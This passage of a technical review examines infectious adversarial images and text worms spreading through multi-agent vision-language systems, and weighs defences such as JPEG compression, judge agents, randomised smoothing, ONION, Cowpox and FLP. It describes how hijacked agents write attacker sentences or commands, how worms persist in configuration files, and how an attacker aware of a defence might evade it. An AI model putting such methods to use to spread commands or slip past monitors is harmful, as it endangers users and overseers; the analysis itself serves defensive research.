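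Lengthening the chat record from 3 to 15 entries made little difference. Differences of a few percentage points are hard to interpret because the paper reports two current ratios at round 16, 82.4% and 89.7%, for what appear to be the same settings with a bound of 16/255.

Gu and colleagues also had the simulation randomly resize, flip and JPEG-compress images as agents received them. The current ratio still climbed to around 90%, then fluctuated. This partly fills the gap left by the studies of single models. However, the attacker had prepared for these specific changes and used much larger alterations, either a 16-pixel border or a bound of 32/255 (an eighth of the brightness range). The experiment doesn't show whether a faint alteration would survive processing that the attacker hadn't expected.

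In another test, half the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, and the image infected almost all the agents in both groups. The researchers had built it to work on both models, and every agent used CLIP for retrieval. Mixing models therefore doesn't protect a population if the attacker knows which models are in it. A model unfamiliar to the attacker might help, as it did against Aichberger and colleagues' image patch. But an agent with an unfamiliar VLM could still pass the image on if its retrieval module used CLIP, without ever showing the harmful behaviour itself.

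Simpler attacks failed. Neither writing the instruction visibly into the image nor planting it in an agent's chat record infected any agents. Attacking one new agent per round could reach at most an eighth of the population in 32 rounds.

### When the image spreads but stops working

The attack sometimes failed when the chats were varied and the alteration was small. Gu and colleagues show three such cases, all with a border of four pixels. The infection ratio rose very slowly in one, dropped suddenly in another and stayed low in the third.

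The image was still spreading in all three. Carriers kept retrieving it and sending it on, so *β* stayed high, but *α* fell because the agents no longer wrote the attacker's sentence. Gu and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped because the conversations had moved too far from the chats used to build the image. Anyone monitoring only the agents' text would have concluded that the outbreak was ending, even though the image was still reaching new albums.

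The failures were also less complete than the figures imply, because the researchers counted only exact matches. Agents often changed a word or two of the harmful sentence, or wrote all of it and then added something irrelevant. When the researchers also accepted similar text, they counted more infections.

Exact wording matters more if the attacker wants to trigger an action, because an extra sentence after a command might stop it from running. In one experiment, the attacker's target output was a command in a format that software could execute, and almost every agent produced it before round 24. The researchers' example command called a placeholder that only printed a message.

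### Did one image in one album reach a million agents?

The paper's best-known result is a simulation of about a million agents, almost all of which became infected within 32 rounds. According to the main text and the appendix, the researchers put the image into 1,024 albums to save computing time, although the caption to the opening figure describes an attacker who puts it into one randomly chosen agent's memory. A run of this size still needed eight high-end graphics processors for nearly a month.

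Starting with one carrier instead of 1,024 would mainly slow the spread. Going from one carrier to 1,024 takes about 14 rounds (2 ln 1,024) in the continuous equation and about 17 in the round-by-round version. The current infection ratio was 96% at round 22, so an outbreak that began with one agent would probably have needed 36 to 39 rounds to get that far.

Starting with 1,024 carriers also removes the risk that the image disappears before it spreads. With a single carrier, this risk is small if retrieval always works. A carrier with a ten-image album would lose the image only if it answered ten times before first asking a question, which has a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The image would be more likely to disappear if the retrieval module sometimes failed to select it.

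One agent carrying the image was enough to spread it through populations of 256 and 1,024 agents, so the claim is well supported at that scale. For a million agents, it is a reasonable extrapolation. The million-agent run also used only one harmful sentence, whereas the results for 256 agents are averages over five.

Gu and colleagues ran two other large simulations, with about 16,000 and 131,000 agents, and again gave the image to one agent in 1,024. The current ratio at round 22 was 95% to 96% in all three simulations. The equation contains only shares of the population, so it predicts this match when the starting share is the same.

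### How realistic is the simulation?

Random pairing helps the image spread because any agent can end up talking to any other. Most working systems have fixed links between agents and far fewer agents. Such spread is more plausible on a platform where agents belonging to many users exchange images, though even there some agents would have far more contacts than others.

The agents also have to store the images they receive, then choose one and send it on without a person looking at it. In the simulation, each album held at most ten images, including the attacker's. Infection was slightly slower in some tests with ten-image albums than with six-image ones, which Gu and colleagues attribute to competition from ordinary images. A real agent might store thousands of images, and the researchers didn't test whether one altered image would be chosen as often from an album that large.

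Shared models also help the attacker. Every agent used the same CLIP encoder, and all agents in a population used the same VLM except in the mixed test. The VLMs always chose their most likely next word, which makes an attack more predictable. Both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP date from 2023, and Gu and colleagues call the random chats a proof of concept.

### Newer models

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) reran the attack while testing a defence in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*. They gave the image to four of 128 agents and set a bound of 16/255. Without a defence, every agent wrote the harmful sentence at least once. This happened with LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and two 2024 models, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL. The current ratio peaked at 91% with Qwen2-VL and 100% with LLaVA-1.5.

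The infection figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical, both without a defence and with an older one. Two models are unlikely to produce exactly the same results, so one set may be a copying error. The Qwen2-VL result is better evidence that the attack works on models that Gu and colleagues didn't test.

Ma and colleagues also infected every LLaVA-1.5 agent using a perturbation bound of 4/255, although Gu and colleagues had reported failures at bounds below 8/255. Starting with four carriers may have helped, and differences in the image or the conversations may have contributed too.

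These tests have two limitations. Both VLMs from 2024 are small downloadable models that are now well behind the strongest systems. Ma and colleagues also kept the random pairing, so their results don't show how the image would spread among agents connected in a chain, a star or a social network.

### Social media, email and text

Aichberger and colleagues point out that a malicious patch in a social media post would act like a computer worm if it made computer-using agents like or share the post. They didn't measure any spread, but they tested whether the patch worked after an agent had opened a browser and found the website by itself. When the agent's VLM always chose the most likely next word, it then wrote the attacker's commands in 42% or 67% of cases on new screenshots, depending on the commands.

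They also argue that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems. That is true if everyone sees the image, but the same rate would be too low for a worm, which keeps growing only if each hijacked agent's repost hijacks more than one other agent on average. One post can reach thousands of agents, which helps the attacker, but many of those agents may run models on which the patch doesn't work.

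Email is another possible route. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) presents Morris II, a worm that uses prompts designed to make a model copy them into its output. One version hides the prompt in an image attachment, which the recipient's email program processes automatically. Another uses text, which an email assistant stores and retrieves when it writes a new message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers tested Morris II in a controlled system with 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, the worm would grow only if each compromised assistant sent more than five messages to unaffected assistants while it still retrieved the prompt.

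Malicious text can be harder to remove than an image in a small album. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a text message that gets an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its configuration file. The agent's software loads this file at the start of every session, so the recovery rate *γ* would be close to zero until someone removed the instructions.

Other results suggest that real networks could slow an outbreak. The agents in *Mind Viruses* (2026) became much more sceptical of self-spreading ideas when the ideas appeared as posts on a simulated social network. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, adversarial instructions lost much of their content at some agents in a star-shaped network but stayed mostly intact at others. Both studies used text, and an altered image may not face the same obstacles, because an agent can forward an exact copy without understanding or agreeing with it.

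None of these studies reports an altered image spreading among agents in public use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* likewise treats Morris II as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not as one that has spread through public email systems.

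## Which defences limit the spread, and what do they cost?

Of the ways to limit the spread of an altered image, damaging the alteration before any agent reads the image takes the least computation. Later defences, which act on decisions, messages or memory, can also catch errors that enter after the image, but most need extra model calls.

### Changing the image

JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Either can destroy a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* tests both on an image-editing agent that runs on Qwen2.5-VL. The attacker had white-box access and a perturbation bound of 16/255, and tried to make the agent write the attacker's editing plan instead of the user's. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

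| What the attacker optimised for | No defence | JPEG compression | Bit-depth reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's plan | 94.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| The plan and low visibility | 85.1% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| The plan and resistance to JPEG | 94.2% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| All three | 86.3% | 6.0% | 4.7% |

Both methods take very little computation. The results also suggest that faint perturbations like those in the encoder studies might not survive an ordinary upload.

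The "resistance to JPEG" in this test was weak, though, because the attacker kept the image similar to its compressed copy but didn't require that copy to fool the model. Gu and colleagues' infectious image did survive random resizing and compression, after they had prepared for both and used larger alterations.

The researchers also consider it a drawback that the agent stopped following helpful instructions after compression. But in this test those instructions were invisible noise, like the harmful ones, whereas real warnings are visible. Compression would probably leave a printed sign readable, so it would also offer little protection against a misleading sign.

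### Separating perception from decision

In one of the study's demonstrations, a user asks a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note warns that the paint is still wet. In another, a nearby artwork contains the words "stop look around", which the robot should ignore. The researchers call an agent's failure to tell these cases apart "trust boundary confusion".

One study tested seven VLMs on image editing and household tasks, using pictures with either a helpful or a misleading instruction added. Its defence divides the work between three agents. An observer transcribes any text and symbols in the image, a judge classifies them as helpful or misleading, and an executor writes the plan. The executor follows the instruction in the image and ignores the user's if the judge chooses "helpful", and does the reverse if the judge chooses "misleading". This takes three model calls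 instead of one.

The table shows how often each model followed plain added text. The attacker could change the scene but had only black-box access.

| Model | Misleading, no defence | Misleading, observer only | Misleading, full defence | Helpful, no defence | Helpful, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
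| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 36.0% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 29.1% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

The defence improved results mostly by getting the models to follow helpful signs, because they rarely followed misleading ones even without it. The best evidence of protection comes from a stronger text attack on GPT-4o, which succeeded 28.7% of the time without the defence and 0.7% with it. A simpler filter that removed all suspicious text blocked every misleading instruction, but also every helpful one.

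With the observer alone, misleading instructions succeeded more often in six of the seven models, although the researchers write that it moderately reduces misleading behaviour. Turning a sign into text seems to make models more likely to obey it. The same problem could affect any system in which a captioner passes text from images to a planner that has no judge.

A judge can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond the Verdict* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested six VLMs on whether text on a web page conflicts with the user's request, using 9,954 pairs of requests and screenshots. Two models with nearly the same precision differed ninefold in how often they detected an attack and also identified the text responsible. When Lee and Choi changed the request so that it endorsed the suspicious command, Qwen3-VL-32B recognised in only 58.7% of cases that the two agreed, compared with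 99.9% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The attack success rate of about 3% that the researchers highlight for the three-agent defence applies only to visible text. The invisible-noise attacks in the first table still succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases, compared with 8% at most after JPEG compression. All three agents use the same VLM, so noise that misleads one may mislead the others. The researchers argue that an attacker who knows the defence would have to deceive both the observer and the judge, but they don't report building such an attack.

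In the car park, this defence could help with the "motorcycle parking" sign, because the observer would transcribe it and the judge could dismiss it. It would help less with a perturbation that makes the bicycle look like a motorcycle to the model, because the judge would have no instruction to assess.

### What the robustness guarantee assumes

The researchers also claim "certified robustness", meaning a proof that no perturbation within some limit can change the result. They base this on randomised smoothing and leave the proof to a supplement. The main paper doesn't state the limit, how to measure it or how much random noise the smoothing adds, so the claim is hard to assess.

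The general theorem gives a sense of what such a guarantee needs. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the standard version, in which a system adds random noise to the image many times and returns the most common result:

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest P(*f*(*x* + *z*) = *c*), where *z* ~ *N*(0, *σ*²*I*).

Here *f* is the original model and *σ* is the strength of the noise. Let *p*₁ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and *p*₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. If *p*₁ > *p*₂, the standard result is that no perturbation *δ* can change the answer as long as

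‖*δ*‖₂ < (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where ‖*δ*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

This limit can be tiny for an attack that changes every pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with *σ* = 0.25, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the limit is 0.32. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a small image, each value can change by about 0.2 steps out of 255, while the study's attacks allowed up to 16 steps.

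A VLM also writes text rather than choosing a class. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) solve this by sorting the output into discrete categories, such as robot commands. Their guarantee requires a bound on how often the sorting goes wrong. They also find that smoothing can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with little loss, but it still requires repeated sampling. The three model calls reported for the three-agent defence are too few for that, so the tested version probably wasn't the one the guarantee covers.

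Even a valid guarantee would only show that the answer is stable. If the model misreads the clean photograph, smoothing can certify the mistake.

### Filtering messages by fluency

Zhou and colleagues tried to protect the HAM³ system with ONION, a filter designed to find odd trigger words that an attacker has planted in text. ONION relies on perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a passage. For *n* words,

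PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ)),

where *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability that the language model gives to word *i* after reading the words before it. ONION removes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity again. If the passage becomes much less surprising without a word, ONION deletes that word. A passage of *n* words therefore needs *n* + 1 calculations.

The filter removed none of the attackers' text in 400 attacked tasks (1,619 steps, all using ReAct), although it triggered 470 times. It often deleted text that the system needed, including file paths and words such as "Tool" and "execution", and this caused runtime failures at a rate of 6.5%. If that is a share of tasks, the filter broke 26 of them. Zhou and colleagues don't report running the filter on tasks without an attack.

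A fluency filter deletes words that look out of place, but fluency has little to do with truth. If an agent captions a picture of a bicycle "a motorcycle leans against a wall", removing "motorcycle" would make the sentence less fluent, and the true caption would get a similar score. The filter is more likely to delete tool names and file paths, which look odd in ordinary prose, than the false claim. Changing the threshold would change how much the filter deletes, but it wouldn't make false claims look less fluent than true ones.

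Zhou and colleagues conclude that systems need checks on meaning or context instead. For example, *VisualMontage* (2026) suggests recording which evidence each claim depends on. In the car park, the system would record that the planner's claims about an engine and a parking space came from the caption, so it could withdraw them if someone corrected the caption. The paper proposes this as future work and doesn't test it.

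### Looking at the original image again

A reviewer could also check a caption against the photograph. Whether this helps depends on what the attacker changed and how independent the second look is from the first.

| What the attacker changed | Same model, same photograph | Different model, same photograph | Any model, separate clean photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message or memory | Likely to help | Likely to help | Likely to help |
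| Faint pixel changes | Likely to repeat the error | Helps if the attack doesn't transfer | Likely to help |
| Visible content | Likely to repeat the error | Likely to repeat the error | Likely to help |

Asking the same model again is a weak check because it may be just as confident the second time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues) describes VLMs that give confident, authoritative answers about the wrong input after an attacker subtly alters an image. The attack changes what the model perceives without making it misbehave, so a filter for harmful requests won't detect it. Relaying visual tokens to another agent wouldn't provide an independent reading of the image either.

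Using a different model as the second one is more promising. In the trust-boundary study, noise that the attacker built for Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in at most 14.2% of cases on InternVL3 and 1.3% on GPT-4o. InternVL3's rate may be low partly because that model rarely acts on anything it reads in an image. GPT-4o followed visible helpful signs much more often, so its low rate is stronger evidence that the noise transfers poorly. But an attacker who knew which second model the system used could try to build one image that works on both, as Gu and colleagues did for two VLMs.

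Re-inspection needs at least one extra model call per image, which adds up on pages with many pictures, as Wu and colleagues found with their caption check. It can also raise many false alarms. Suppose two captioners disagree about 5% of unaltered photographs, and attackers alter one photograph in 1,000. Even if the captioners disagree about every altered one, only about 1 disagreement in 51 would come from an attack. The system would also need a way to decide which captioner was right, and an evaluator that has only the false caption would be little help.

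### Spreading a cure through memory

*Cowpox* counters Gu and colleagues' infectious image with another image that spreads the same way. The defender controls only a few agents and knows their models and retrieval modules. The attacker starts with full access to one agent. A language model in each of the defender's agents checks that agent's answers for harmful content. When it finds some, the agent creates a "cure" image, which retrieval modules rank above the harmful one but which leads to ordinary answers. Other agents then pick up the cure in their normal chats.

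The agent can make a cure by altering either a harmless image or the harmful one to raise its retrieval score. Altering the harmful image usually also erases its harmful effect, even though the agent optimises only the retrieval score.

Let *i* be the share of infected agents and *k* the share with the cure. In a chat between the two kinds, let *u* be the chance that a questioner with the cure converts an infected answerer, and *v* the chance that an infected questioner reinfects a cured answerer. With *β* as in the epidemic equation, the infected share changes in each round by

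½[*βi*(1 − *i* − *k*) − (*u* − *v*)*ik*].

The infection eventually dies out if *u* > *v*, which the researchers take to mean that the cure has a higher average retrieval score than the harmful image. The cure can work even when *β* is well above 2*γ*, the threshold at which the image would die out on its own. The proof assumes a large population in which agents effectively never lose an image.

Even when the condition holds, a large outbreak can still happen before the cure spreads widely. Suppose *β* = *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.1, with 60% of agents infected and 10% cured. In the next round, 7.2% of all agents become infected, while the cure reduces the infected share by only 2.1 percentage points. The infected share keeps growing until the cure is more common.

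The experiments show the same pattern. The researchers ran Cowpox on 4 of 128 agents, all using LLaVA-1.5. The table gives results for cures made from the harmful image.

| Alteration | Peak infection, no defence | Peak, Cowpox | Round 50, no defence | Round 50, Cowpox | Ever infected by round 32, Cowpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, 6 pixels | 99.2% | 74.2% | 93.8% | 3.1% | 90.6% |
| Border, 8 pixels | 99.2% | 75.8% | 98.8% | 1.6% | 91.4% |
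| All pixels, 8/255 | 99.2% | 55.5% | 96.9% | 3.1% | 83.6% |
| All pixels, 16/255 | 100.0% | 68.8% | 93.8% | 2.3% | 89.8% |

Cowpox is therefore better at recovery than prevention. Recovery may be enough if infected agents only write something offensive, but not if a single harmful command can delete a file. With 16 defended agents, the peak fell to about 40%.

Some of the early figures can't be right. For two of the four attacks, the results without a defence show 60.9% of agents infected at round 16 but only 43.8% ever infected by then. The later rounds don't have this problem.

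The inspector's error rates are also higher than they first appear. The researchers report that after three checks it has 89.1% accuracy, 7.9% false positives and 3.0% false negatives. These add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all test cases rather than separate error rates. If half the cases were harmless, the inspector wrongly flagged about 16% of them. The researchers argue that these errors matter little because so few agents run the inspector.

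In a system with no infection, Cowpox had almost no effect on how well the agents answered questions. The researchers don't report how much computation Cowpox needs, including for the inspections and the optimisation of each cure.

The researchers tested an attacker who knows the defence. At round 65, this attacker optimised a cure image into a new harmful one. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. The researchers argue that a cure is always easier to make than a harmful image, because it needs only a high retrieval score, while the harmful image must also produce the attacker's output. Even so, each new image could infect many agents before its cure takes effect.

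### The objection that cured agents become uniform

Cowpox's cure spreads because agents prefer it to other images, and the proof that Cowpox works shows that the share of agents with the cure approaches 100%. Ma and colleagues object that this replaces one dominant image with another. Cowpox's developers acknowledge that conversations may become monotonous.

Ma and colleagues measured how varied the agents' chosen images were, relative to a system under no attack. After 64 rounds on LLaVA-1.5, systems with Cowpox retained 41% to 60% of the unattacked system's variety, while those with no defence retained 27% to 29%. Cowpox changed the subject matter of the agents' text but left it about as varied as normal, with an average dispersion of 0.47 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 without an attack.

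The alternative that they propose, Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), removes harmful images instead of outcompeting them. Before a real chat, each agent plays several fictional characters and simulates chats between them. A healthy agent's characters choose different images and write different things, while an infected agent's keep returning to the attacker's image and sentence. FLP measures the variety of images as

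*H* = −Σ *p*(*I*) ln *p*(*I*),

where *p*(*I*) is the share of simulated chats that retrieve image *I*. It also measures how much the text differs between chats, and flags an agent only if both measures are low.

If the text has changed sharply since the last simulation, FLP treats this as a sign of a recent infection and deletes the latest image and chat record. Otherwise, it splits the album in half, tests each half, and keeps dividing any suspicious part until three or fewer images remain in it, then deletes those images.

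FLP prevented outbreaks that Cowpox only cured after they had started. Across eight attack settings, the highest cumulative infection rate with FLP was 5.47% (7 of 128 agents), compared with 100% without a defence. In most settings, the rate with FLP was zero. However, every agent ran FLP, while only a few ran Cowpox, so the comparison partly reflects how much of the system the defender controls.

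### False alarms and cost

FLP wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of healthy agents in a test. At those rates, if 4 of 128 agents carried the harmful image, FLP would raise about eight false alarms and at most four correct ones. The researchers report that 70% of the agents in the test carried the image, but their accuracy and precision figures are consistent with 30%.

The default settings help explain the false alarms. Four characters make only two simulated chats, so *H* has just two possible values, depending on whether the chats chose the same image. Two random choices from a ten-image album would match 10% of the time. FLP wrongly flagged 12.3% of healthy agents using *H* alone, and 6.8% after the text measure was added.

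In a separate test of the clean-up, FLP removed 97.7% of harmful images but also about a fifth of the harmless ones. It preserved the normal variety of images on LLaVA-1.5, but only 54% of it on InternVL2 after 64 rounds. Ma and colleagues leave out InternVL2 when they describe how well FLP preserves variety.

Ma and colleagues report that the default version of FLP takes twice as long as a version that uses one character. The increase over an undefended system is probably larger. Each agent simulates two chats, and each simulated chat requires a plan, a question and an answer, which makes six pieces of text per agent. A real chat requires three pieces for two agents, or 1.5 per agent. Agents could run the simulations while idle, as Ma and colleagues suggest, but this wouldn't reduce the total computation.

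Ma and colleagues don't test FLP against an attacker who knows about it. They argue that such an attacker faces a conflict, because an infectious image needs repetitive behaviour to spread reliably, and FLP detects repetition. But FLP flags an agent only when both the images and the text lack variety, so an attacker may need to evade only one test. For example, an image could dominate retrieval while producing differently worded harmful messages.

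False perceptions might get past both memory defences. If an infectious image made agents describe bicycles as motorcycles, Cowpox's inspector would find nothing malicious in the text. FLP might also miss the error if the agents described the motorcycle in different ways.
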